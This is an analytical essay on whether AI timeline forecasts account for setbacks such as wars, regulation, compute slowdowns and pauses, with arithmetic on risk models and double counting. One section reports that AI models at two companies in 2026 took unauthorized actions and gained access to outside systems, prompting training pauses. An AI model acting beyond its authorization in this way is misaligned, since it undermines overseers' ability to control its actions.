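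A forecast that extends a past trend includes setbacks of the kind and frequency that occurred while the trend was measured. It spreads their effect evenly over the future, which is reasonable for frequent small problems. But it gives too narrow a range of outcomes for large ones, because the next three years will either include a year-long stoppage or not.

The choice of period matters a great deal. METR's task lengths doubled about every 7 months over 2019 to 2025, but about every 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, and Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a median of 4.5 months. The longer period includes the Covid-19 pandemic, so whatever delay the pandemic caused is in the 7-month figure, even though they assume no pandemic. The shorter period contains none of it. (This doesn't mean that the pandemic explains the difference between the two. Kokotajlo thinks a likelier cause is that companies greatly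 increased training by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error, from 2024.)

A newer method relies on an even shorter record. In August 2026 the AI Futures forecasters gave the most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 and estimated that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. He guessed that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

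Much of the evidence for that growth rate comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of the uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Kokotajlo used a slower rate than the surveys imply, partly out of deference to colleagues. But seven months is far too short to show how often AI development is seriously interrupted.

Even six years is a short record for rare disasters. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is about an 89% chance that a six-year record contains no example of it. A trend fitted to that record would make no allowance for such a disaster, yet the chance of at least one over the following ten years is about 18%. If the record happened to include one, the fitted trend would overestimate the delay. Scenario writers face a related problem. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland points out that a story built from the most likely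 event each month will have too few extraordinary events.

The war in Iran may be a recent example of a shock that is already in the data. According to Epoch AI's *War in Iran and AI*, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas and raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70%. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea generate roughly 30–40% of their electricity from gas. If the higher prices slowed chip production or investment, trends fitted to those months already reflect some of the damage. Adjusting those trends for the war's full effect would count part of it twice, but they would still not include the effect of a new war over Taiwan.

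Existing problems can also get worse. Halstead thinks that "epistemics and alignment", roughly an AI's judgment and its willingness to do what people want, could become the main obstacle to an Automated Coder. In the August update he argues that this "should already be priced into the uplift trend", because such problems have already reduced the uplift. But he adds that it might not be, if these qualities improve more slowly than technical skill and technical skill can't make up for them. They would then hold AI back more than they have so far, and uplift would fall below the trend.

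I think the same applies to regulation. A trend includes the delay from rules in force while it was measured, and extrapolating it assumes that rules will keep slowing progress by the same proportion. The trend can't include the delay from a licensing law that a legislature passes next year in response to more capable systems.

A trend becomes less reliable the further ahead a forecaster extrapolates it. AI Futures Project suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a trend will last about as long again as it already has, and says nobody should confidently extend METR's trend for thirty years. Its simulations still run into the 2050s and beyond because some haven't reached the milestone by then. Lifland manually widened this part of the forecast, moving his 90% date for the Automated Coder from 2062 to 2085.

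Earlier models, such as Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", extrapolated computing power. The report estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, allowed for better algorithms, and projected when that much would be available. A forecaster can include a chip war or an investment bust in this kind of model by assuming slower growth in compute. A ban on training large models has no obvious place in it, because the compute could exist without anyone being allowed to use it. Cotra's median of 2052 doesn't by itself show whether she made a separate allowance for disruption, so it shouldn't be read as either assuming no setbacks or accounting for them without checking the report's assumptions.

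## Do forecasters give setbacks enough weight?

Nobody has shown that forecasters give setbacks enough weight. An unconditional question covers every setback because its wording excludes none, but the people answering it may not have thought about wars or regulations. Psychologists have found that people planning their own work pay too little attention to what could go wrong. But AI forecasters mostly predict other people's work, and on benchmarks they have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it.

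Suppose someone asks an AI researcher when AGI will exist, and she pictures the next few generations of models and answers 2035. The question sets no conditions, which implies an inclusion share (λ) of 1, so if a war delays AGI until 2040, her forecast is wrong. But if she would also have answered 2035 given a guarantee of no war, pause or new regulation, her date makes no allowance for them, and her reasoning gives a λ of 0. Comparing the two answers is a fairly good test, though it can't distinguish someone who forgot about setbacks from someone who considered them and decided they wouldn't matter.

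### What panelists write about

The most direct evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose members explain their forecasts in written rationales. Murphy and colleagues analyzed 1.7 million words of these rationales. The table lists the main reasons they report for low forecasts on six of the panel's questions.

| Question | Reasons for a low forecast |
|---|---|
| General AI progress by 2030 | Limits of current methods, robotics, training data, compute, energy, unreliable systems |
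| AI's impact on society by 2040 | Growth levels off, regulation, physical bottlenecks |
| Driverless taxi rides | Hard to extend to new cities, snow, cost, a patchwork of regulation, resistance from unions |
| Sales of AI-discovered drugs | Slow regulatory approval |
| Electricity used by AI | Data centers, chips, permits, cooling water, transmission lines |
| Private investment in AI | Productivity gains come too slowly, an investment bubble bursts |

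The question about general progress by 2030 is the closest to a timeline forecast. The main reasons panelists gave for expecting slow progress on that question are all obstacles within the research or its inputs. Regulation comes up mainly on questions about deployment. The summaries mention rivalry between countries only as a reason for faster growth. Some panelists thought national security would justify enough investment to overcome shortages, and one warned of an arms race with China over electricity.

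Murphy and colleagues use words such as "many", "often" and "some" instead of counts to describe how common each reason was, so their summaries don't show what share of the panel considered a war or a pause. Even exact counts would be hard to interpret. Expert rationales averaged 92 words, and only 8% exceeded 200, so most experts had room for little beyond their main reasons. Murphy and colleagues also looked for what separates high forecasts from low ones. If every panelist had allowed for the same 10% chance of war, this would explain none of their disagreement and might never appear in a summary. When a panelist does mention regulation, the summaries don't show whether it moved the forecast by a month or by ten years.

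When asked directly, panelists treat government action as plausible. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that safety concerns would lead the US, UK or EU to restrict an AI system's first public release by 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034. Panelists who expected it early pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and to powers under the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected it late argued that companies' own restraint would replace state action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a system rather than whether a company may release it.

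That survey closed on June 10. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count as a restriction on release because Anthropic had already released the models. A forecaster could have carefully estimated the chance of a restriction on release and still have failed to anticipate the suspension.

The panel had given its median AGI date of 2050 a few weeks earlier. Since a restriction on release could delay AGI, a panelist who saw an even chance of one by 2030 ought to have taken it into account. But people don't always apply their beliefs about one question when answering another. In the survey that produced the 2050 date, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the article announcing the results doesn't include the answers. They would show which setbacks panelists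 find important when prompted, but not whether those setbacks influenced the date.

### Why the most likely story has no setbacks

A forecaster can believe that setbacks are likely and still leave them all out, simply by imagining the future one step at a time. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month of a major disruption. In any given month, the most likely outcome is that nothing happens. A story that always follows the most likely outcome will therefore contain no disruptions, however long it runs. Yet over 30 months the chance of at least one is

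1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 60%.

The calm story is still more likely than any other single story. It has a probability of about 40%, compared with about 1.2% for a story with one disruption in, say, the eleventh month and none in the others. But there are 30 different stories with one disruption and hundreds with two, and together the disrupted stories are more likely than the calm one. (This assumes that the months are independent. If disruptions tend to come in clusters, more of the 30-month periods will have none.)

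In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland uses the 3% figure to explain why a story built this way has too few "super crazy" events. He thinks *AI 2027* probably should have included more, though any particular one would have been unlikely and given critics something to attack. Some such events could speed AI up rather than slow it down, so his example doesn't by itself show that the scenario moves too fast.

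One criticism of *AI 2027* compares its method to scheduling a building project, where planners work out the most plausible next step, then the one after that. Building projects tend to overrun. A hardware breakthrough might bring an AI milestone forward somewhat, but a war or strict regulation could push it back much further. A scenario that leaves out such surprises therefore gives a date near the most likely year, and the median comes later. *AI 2027* describes its own dates in the same way.

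The criticism applies more to the story than to the probability forecasts published with it. According to Lifland, the team prepared the timelines forecast fairly late, mainly to explain its reasoning, and made few changes to the story's dates because resetting it in another year would have taken so much work. A simulation also produces a distribution of outcomes that includes slow runs. The problem is probably worse for a survey respondent who has no model, imagines one plausible story and reports the year it ends as a median.

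### What experiments on planning found

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) asked 37 students when they would finish their honours theses, and then when they would finish if everything went as well, or as poorly, as it possibly could.

| Students' theses | Average number of days |
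|---|---|
| If everything went well | 27 |
| Best guess | 34 |
| If everything went poorly | 49 |
| Actual time | 56 |

Only about 30% of the students finished by their best-guess date, and fewer than half finished by their worst-case date. They allowed extra time for the worst case, but not enough. When Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while making predictions, the students talked mostly about how they would do the task and seldom about past tasks or possible problems. In another experiment, the optimistic bias disappeared among students who had to connect their prediction to their past experience.

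Thinking about what could go wrong may not be enough to change people's predictions. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios While Predicting Task Completion Times* (2000), Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues had people describe a pessimistic scenario for one of their own tasks, either alone or with an optimistic one, before predicting when they would finish. Even plausible pessimistic scenarios made no real difference to the predictions. This is another reason not to assume that a panelist who writes about regulation has forecast a later date because of it.

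Listing the parts of a task works better. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans (2004), in *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate*, studied tasks such as holiday shopping, formatting a document and preparing food. People who first broke the task into its parts predicted that it would take longer, and the effect was larger for tasks with more parts. The benchmarks-and-gaps model does something similar for AI by adding time for each difference between benchmark tasks and real work, and it gave Lifland a later date than his other model. But Kruger and Evans's participants listed things they would have to do. A war or a pause isn't a necessary part of building AGI, so someone could list every technical step and still forget both.

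An older experiment on car trouble is closer to the problem of missing setbacks. In *Fault Trees*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. The full diagram had six named causes, such as a weak battery or a faulty ignition system, and a category for all other problems, to which people assigned 7.8% of failures. Other participants saw a diagram without three of the named causes. They should have moved those causes' share into "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it.

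| Causes removed | "All other problems" should have received | It received |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine faults | 61.1% | 22.7% |

In the first case, people added 6.2 percentage points to the last category, about 16% of the 39 points they should have added. In the second, they added about 28% of what they should have. Experienced mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing. An AI forecaster who thinks carefully about compute and algorithms, then adds a small margin for "everything else", may be making the same mistake. These percentages can't be applied directly to AI forecasts, because nobody knows whether people neglect the risk of war as much as the risk of a flat battery.

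Listing setbacks separately can also lead forecasters to give them too much weight. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a cause more weight when it appeared as two separate branches than when it appeared as one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated five kinds of setback separately, so their combined 38% chance of avoiding derailment may be lower than if they had estimated all five together.

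### Do these findings apply to AI forecasters?

The planning experiments apply best to people forecasting their own work. In the last of their 1994 studies, Buehler and colleagues had observers predict when someone else would finish a task. The observers overestimated how long it would take, and they made more use of the other person's past experience. Newby-Clark and colleagues also found that people took pessimistic scenarios into account when predicting for somebody else. An economist or superforecaster who predicts what OpenAI will build is an observer, so the planning fallacy gives little reason to expect their dates to be too early.

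Leaders of AI companies are the obvious people to suspect of the planning fallacy. Murphy and colleagues report that these leaders predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while the average expert on the panel gives only a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 will look "rapid". The planning fallacy could explain this difference, but other explanations fit equally well, since company leaders know about unreleased systems and also gain from impressing investors.

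The panel includes people who work in the AI industry as well as computer scientists, economists and policy experts, which allows a rough test. If working in the industry made people overlook obstacles, the industry members should expect faster progress than the others. Murphy and colleagues compared the groups 408 times and found statistically significant differences in 32 cases, not many more than the 20 or so expected by chance. The groups are small, so the comparisons could have missed a modest difference, and someone who works at an AI company isn't necessarily forecasting their own project. Still, the results don't support the idea that the panel's industry members are especially optimistic.

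People in the fault-tree experiment gave too little weight to causes they couldn't see, even though none of them were predicting their own success. For outsiders' forecasts, this is the better reason to suspect that setbacks get too little weight.

### What past AI forecasts show

If forecasters regularly ignored setbacks and got everything else right, AI would regularly arrive later than they predicted. Some famous forecasts did give dates that were too early. According to AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Sarma and colleagues mention that forecasters have historically tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they made the forecast. These forecasters may have left out setbacks, or they may have underestimated how hard the problem was.

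Recent forecasts about nearer events have mostly erred in the other direction. The research group Epoch AI reviewed predictions for the end of 2025 that 421 people made in an AI Digest survey. These forecasters expected very fast progress in general, and half thought HLMI would arrive by 2030.

| What people predicted | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
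| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

In two of these errors, forecasters gave too much weight to a possible source of resistance. Many of those who explained their Cybench predictions thought AI companies would be reluctant to report high scores, since good results on cybersecurity tasks would bring more scrutiny. According to Epoch AI, they overestimated this reluctance. Forecasters also expected the public to become much more worried about technology than it did, and public concern can lead to regulation. But only a few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts,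 and a reluctance to publish scores would have hidden progress without slowing it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panels have underestimated progress more clearly. In 2022 the institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on long-term risks, and by mid-2025 it could check 38 of their near-term predictions. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* notes that this was especially true of the superforecasters. Language models did much better than the forecasters had predicted on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading respectively.

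The pattern continued in the newer panel. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and a single good or bad result would change the score a lot. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. METR's measurement for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, added on May 8 while the survey was still open, was already 3.1 hours.

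### Two errors can cancel out

These results show that many forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. The same people may still have given setbacks too little weight, because a forecast can be too pessimistic about the research and too optimistic about the rest of the world.

In the earlier example, the chance of arrival by 2035 is 60% without setbacks and 48% with them. If those figures are correct, a forecaster who underestimates the technology might put the no-setback chance at only 48%, forget about setbacks and publish 48%. Her forecast would be right even though it made no allowance for setbacks. If she had put the no-setback chance at 40% instead, her forecast would have been too low, even though she had still ignored setbacks.

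Forecasters who learn from their benchmark errors could therefore expose their failure to account for setbacks. If the first forecaster sees faster progress than she expected and correctly raises her no-setback chance from 48% to 60%, but still doesn't think about setbacks, she will publish 60%. Her forecast will then go from correct to 12 points too high, even though her view of the technology has improved.

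Benchmark questions are also a poor test of how people weigh rare events. Most cover only a year or so, and companies may already have the chips and have done much of the training for the models that will set the records, so a new law or a war might have little effect on scores in that time. Even several years without a serious disruption would be only weak evidence that people who worried about one had overestimated the risk. Five such years in a row have a 59% chance if the true risk is 10% a year and an 86% chance if it is 3%.

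Forecasts of the setbacks themselves are a better test. The median expert thought there was a 25% chance that any of the three governments would restrict a release by the end of 2028. One such result can't show whether 25% was a reasonable estimate, but results from many questions about wars, regulations, export controls and company pauses could show whether forecasters' probabilities for these events tend to be too low. To find out whether those probabilities influence their AI dates, researchers would also need to ask the same people for dates with and without setbacks.

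## How much delay would a setback cause?

A setback could delay an AI milestone by anything from a few days to several decades. A risk model, which is a separate estimate of how likely setbacks are and how much delay they cause, needs four inputs for each setback:

- the chance that it happens
- when it happens
- how long the interruption lasts, and how far progress slows during it
- how much of the lost progress companies later recover

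Suppose a chip shortage lasts 24 months and AI advances at half its normal speed throughout. AI is then 12 months behind where it would have been. If companies later make up a third of that, the milestone arrives 8 months late:

24 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 1/3) = 8.

If the shortage would delay the milestone by 8 months and has a 30% chance of happening, the average delay is 2.4 months. The actual delay would be either 8 months or zero.

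The 8-month delay also depends on the milestone being far off when the shortage began. If 6 months of work remained, it would take 12 months at half speed. The milestone would arrive halfway through the shortage, only 6 months late.

Recovery is usually the hardest input to estimate. During a chip shortage, researchers may find methods that need fewer chips. New chips may keep arriving during a pause in training, so companies could train a much larger model as soon as the pause ends. This effect, which people who study pauses call an overhang, could cancel much of the delay. But catching up takes time, so recovery shortens the delay less for a milestone due soon after the interruption than for one due ten years later.

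### Why a short timeline has less risk

A war that starts after AI reaches the milestone can't delay it. The relevant chance is therefore the chance of a setback before arrival, which depends on how far away arrival is. If a setback has a 5% chance each year, the chance of at least one within n years is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

That gives about 10% over two years and 64% over twenty. Someone who expects AGI in two years but uses the twenty-year figure overstates the risk more than sixfold.

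Most forecasters are unsure when AI will arrive, so they need to average the risk of a setback over the dates they consider possible. If the chance of a setback is 10% within two years and 64% within twenty, and AI is equally likely to arrive at either date, the chance of a setback before it arrives is 37%. Using the average wait of eleven years instead would give 43%, which is too high because each extra year adds less risk than the one before.

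Two people can agree about politics and still disagree about whether politics will delay AI, if they expect AI to take different lengths of time. In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) expected AI to take longer than in the *AI 2027* scenario, which would give the US government much more time to intervene. They thought this might be the most important consideration of all. A delay also leaves more time for another setback. At the same 5% annual rate, a war that sets AI back by two years adds about a 10% chance of one.

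### When setbacks overlap

Suppose a war, a recession and a strict new law each have a 20% chance of happening before AI arrives. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

If three setbacks each have a 20% chance of happening and always happen together, the chance of at least one is only 20%. Adding the three chances to get 60% is correct only if no two of the setbacks can both happen.

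The delays also may not add together, because setbacks can overlap. If a war stops all progress for three years and a two-year pause falls within that time, the total delay is three years, not five. The table shows the effect of overlap when each of the three setbacks would stop progress for two years.

| How the three setbacks are related | Chance of at least one | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, and one always ends before the next begins | 49% | 1.2 years |
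| Independent, but any that occur run at the same time | 49% | 1.0 years |
| Always together, and at the same time | 20% | 0.4 years |

A forecaster who estimates the average delay for each of the three setbacks separately (0.4 years) and adds them will always get 1.2 years, which is three times the correct figure in the last row.

One setback can make another more or less likely. A war over Taiwan would slow AI mainly by causing a chip shortage, so a model that lists the war and the shortage separately has to avoid counting the same delay twice. The war might also make an AI treaty less likely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that there would be little room for coordination on AI if governments came to see it as a matter of national security during a war.

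### Slower growth in compute

Several setbacks have published estimates, but none of the estimates below supplies all four inputs. The forum post on Taiwan collects figures for a war. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models what happens if companies add computing power more slowly. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives odds for a negotiated pause.

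| Setback | Chance | Size | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower compute growth | Not estimated | A milestone due in 2029 moves to 2033 | Compute keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate |
| Invasion of Taiwan | 22% by the end of 2027, 37% before 2030 | Chip production suffers for 20 months, or for about 15 years | Chip production without a war |
| Pause agreed by the US and China | 40% before AI becomes unstoppable | Could buy 20–50 years | No nuclear war and no international pause |

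Whitfill and colleagues use METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete with a given reliability. In their model, longer horizons come from more computing power for training and from better algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing power. Both sources of progress therefore depend on compute, and this gives a simple rule:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth).

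If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

They then apply the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, which imply that its compute will grow at about the usual rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They estimate that this slowdown would delay AI that can do one-month tasks with 50% reliability from 2029, the date the trend suggests, to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

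The delay is longer at 80% because AI still has further to go when the slowdown begins. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 7 months before the slowdown and every 14 months after it. A milestone two doublings away when growth slows comes 14 months late, and one six doublings away comes 42 months late. A temporary stop instead delays every later milestone by the same amount, unless companies catch up.

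The evidence for the rule is decent but limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. Time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, though the increase levelled off somewhat for the largest models. If returns to compute do shrink this way, delays get longer, with a one-week time horizon coming seven years late instead of two. Allowing for human researchers' work makes less difference, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

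The model also excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI speeds up AI research so much that software keeps improving faster and faster without more chips. If that can happen, a compute slowdown would matter less.

The baseline also now looks too slow, because it uses METR's 7-month doubling time instead of the faster pace since 2024. The Mythos preview has a time horizon of 3.1 hours at 80% reliability, nearly six doublings short of a working month of about 167 hours. At 3.5 months per doubling, AI would reach a one-month horizon around the start of 2028, just as OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. Most of the seven-year delay would then disappear, because the slowdown would come too late to cause it.

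### A war over Taiwan

The odds in the table are from when the author wrote the Taiwan post, and come from Manifold, a site where people bet on future events. Together they imply a risk of about 10% a year in 2028 and 2029 if no invasion has happened by then. The author thinks 22% by the end of 2027 may be a bit high. But these markets probably don't count a blockade, which could also cut off the supply of chips, and other markets gave higher odds for more limited conflicts.

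The post's two figures for the size of the setback come from sources it cites, and both concern chips rather than AI. One source estimates that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads in advanced chips. Another predicts that world microprocessor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. The post's author calls his own thoughts on the effects mostly speculation.

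Neither figure is a forecast of how long AI would be delayed, because AI companies would still have the chips they already owned, and factories such as TSMC's in Arizona and Intel's would keep producing some new ones. A rough conversion assumes that the total supply of AI computing power stays flat for the 20 months. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, time horizons would stop growing too, and AI would end up 20 months behind. The actual delay would probably be somewhat smaller, since researchers could keep improving algorithms with existing chips, though more and more slowly.

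How much of the delay is permanent depends on how quickly compute grows after the war. If it grows at its old rate from the lower level, AI stays about 20 months behind. If manufacturers build quickly enough to bring compute up to the level it would have reached without the war, the same model implies that AI eventually catches up completely. The post doesn't estimate how quickly compute would recover, which may matter as much as the length of the war.

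The 15-year prediction is harder to convert into a delay. Chips wear out, so the supply of computing power might shrink, but existing AI models wouldn't get worse. A rule based on six years of rapid growth is of little use in that situation.

### A negotiated pause

Alexander's 40% is the chance that the US and China agree to a well-designed pause before the "point of no return", after which humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He thinks such a pause could buy 20 to 50 years. Multiplying 40% by the midpoint of 35 years gives an average delay of 14 years, which would be the wrong number to use for AGI.

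The deadline in Alexander's forecast is the point of no return, which he expects to come after AGI, with an even chance that the gap is longer than ten years. A pause agreed during that gap would come too late to delay AGI, so the chance of a pause that does delay it must be below 40%, though he doesn't say how far below. His only other figure is a 15% chance that talks would succeed if the US decided today that it wanted a pause. He calls that scenario "kind of a crazy hypothetical" under the Trump administration.

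The 20 to 50 years are also something of an upper limit on the delay. He says the two countries might not need all of that time, and the agreement he has in mind would hold training to a slow, agreed rate instead of stopping it. Because progress would continue, a 30-year pause would delay AGI by less than 30 years.

In the other direction, the 40% leaves out weaker agreements. Alexander thinks a treaty with "Pause AI" in its title would probably be a mediocre compromise, and a compromise could still delay AI by a year or two. A complete risk model would need separate estimates of how likely such a deal is and how long it would delay AI.

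Estimates for domestic regulation are also hard to reuse. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 30% chance of derailment by regulation combines the chance of a law with the length of the delay, and readers can't separate the two without more information from the forecasters.

### Regulation may delay use more than capability

Alexander treats regulation mainly as a delay to the use of AI. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the "diffusion gap" as the time from AGI until AI actually does half of those jobs. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under 3 years and a 50% chance that it is under 10. Regulation accounts for much of the chance that the gap is longer than 3 years and nearly all of the chance that it is longer than 10.

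He doesn't expect regulators to hold AI back indefinitely. He estimates that regulation delayed even Waymo, the driverless taxi company, by only about five years. Some jobs won't need government approval, and he thinks success in those will help AI companies win permission elsewhere.

AI could become much more capable during a regulatory delay. Alexander gives an even chance that AI becomes obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields within four years of AGI. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and more than half of jobs are automated by the late 2030s. Five more years of regulatory delay would push that level of automation into the 2040s but might not delay AGI.

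The two dates aren't fully independent, because AI companies pay for research partly with money from customers. Whitfill and colleagues' rule roughly implies that if a ban on some uses of AI slowed compute growth by a tenth, time horizons would also grow about a tenth more slowly. Over a five-year delay in use, capability would then fall about half a year behind. The effect could be larger if investors lost confidence, or smaller if they kept funding research in the hope of later profits.

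### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 after their models gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems. The pauses lasted weeks, and neither company stopped all its research.

OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold after that, while smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued. OpenAI wrote that some training of its most advanced models, Astra, already met the new security requirements, but that many other jobs would stay paused until it moved them to safer systems.

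News reports differ on how much training Anthropic paused. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, which could mean all such training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says the company paused "some" training, along with outside cybersecurity evaluations and, briefly, in-house tests. According to a more precise summary with the same title on OODA Loop, Anthropic paused training for several weeks in higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the settings in which a model practises tasks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time Anthropic announced the pause, though some environments were still awaiting review. A risk model based on Nolan's sentence alone could easily overstate the interruption.

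OpenAI paused again in late September, this time stopping the training of its most capable models. It resumed on October 1, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported three weeks later. Even if OpenAI made up none of the lost time, the two pauses together would have delayed most of the affected work by about a month, and the largest runs by somewhat more.

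OpenAI also called off a release, as Stanciuc (2026) reported at the end of September in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, so if it counts as the replacement, customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". A milestone that requires AI to do a job reliably without supervision depends on that ability, so releasing the model on time wouldn't have brought the milestone any closer, even though the model already existed inside the company.

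The pauses could have slowed AI down without yet affecting benchmark scores. In September 2026, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, was still rising at its usual rate of about 14 points a year. But the models with the best scores at the time had probably done most of their training before the pauses, so any lost progress would appear only in later models. Two weeks of progress is also only about half a point, too little to notice. And the trend follows the best model from any company, so one company can fall behind without changing it.

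The scores from November cover models that came out after the pauses. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives results from another index, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60, compared with 57 for the Astra model that OpenAI had released in September. AI clearly kept improving, but an index can't measure how much the pauses delayed it, because nobody knows what these companies would have released by November otherwise. The companies could make the delay easier to estimate by publishing the planned and actual completion dates of the training runs they stopped.

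The pauses are more useful as evidence of how often pauses happen. Two leading companies paused some of their training three times within about three months, so a risk model might reasonably treat another company pause within a year as very likely. It would then have to assume that the pause lasts weeks. Combining the high chance of a company pause with the 20 to 50 years of Alexander's treaty would produce a very long delay that neither source supports.

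## When does adding a risk model count the same delay twice?

Adding a risk model to a forecast counts a delay twice when the forecast already allows for the setback that causes it. For example, pushing back an expert panel's unconditional date to account for the chance of a war counts that delay twice, unless the panel overlooked wars. The same adjustment is correct for a forecast that assumes no setbacks. Because the arithmetic is the same in both cases, the only way to tell them apart is to check what the forecast assumes.

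### Discounting a probability twice

Let N be the no-setback probability of arrival by some date, and k the discount factor for that date. The unconditional probability is kN. An analyst who mistakes kN for a no-setback forecast and discounts it again gets

k × kN = k²N.

In the running example, N is 60% and k is 0.8, so the correct unconditional probability is 48%. Applying the discount a second time gives 38.4%, which is a fifth too low. For 38.4% to be right, the chance of a setback would have to be 54% instead of 30%, with each setback doing the same damage.

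A cruder version of the error is to multiply 48% by the 70% chance that no setback occurs, which gives 33.6%. This result is even lower because it also assumes that a setback rules out arrival by 2035, which this forecaster does not believe. Of the 14.4 points of error, 9.6 come from double counting and 4.8 from this extra assumption.

The same forecaster's figures for other years show how the error changes with the deadline.

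| Arrival by the end of | Without a setback | Unconditional | After a second discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 50% | 38% | 29% |
| 2035 | 60% | 48% | 38% |
| 2036 | 62% | 50% | 40% |
| 2100 | 93% | 90% | 87% |

For a given chance without setbacks, counting setbacks twice causes the largest error in percentage points when they halve that chance. If setbacks cut a 60% chance to 30%, applying the same discount again cuts it to 15%. The error is small in forecasts for 2100, because most setbacks have had time to pass by then.

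### Adding the same delay to a date twice

Double counting is probably easier to miss with dates, because a delay in months or years looks like something you can add to any forecast. Suppose that without setbacks the milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time between the start of 2027 and the start of 2039. The median is the start of 2033. Now add a 30% chance of a setback that delays arrival by five years. (To keep the sums simple, this chance is the same for early and late arrivals, although a milestone that arrives early has less time to run into a setback.)

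To find the new median, let x be the number of years after the start of 2027. The 70% of worlds without a setback follow the original schedule, and the other 30% follow it five years late. For dates between 2032 and 2039, the chance of arrival is

0.7 × x/12 + 0.3 × (x − 5)/12 = (x − 1.5)/12.

This reaches 50% when x is 7.5, so the unconditional median is the middle of 2034. The average delay is also 1.5 years (30% of five). An analyst who adds the average delay to the mid-2034 median, not realising that it already includes setbacks, will get the start of 2036.

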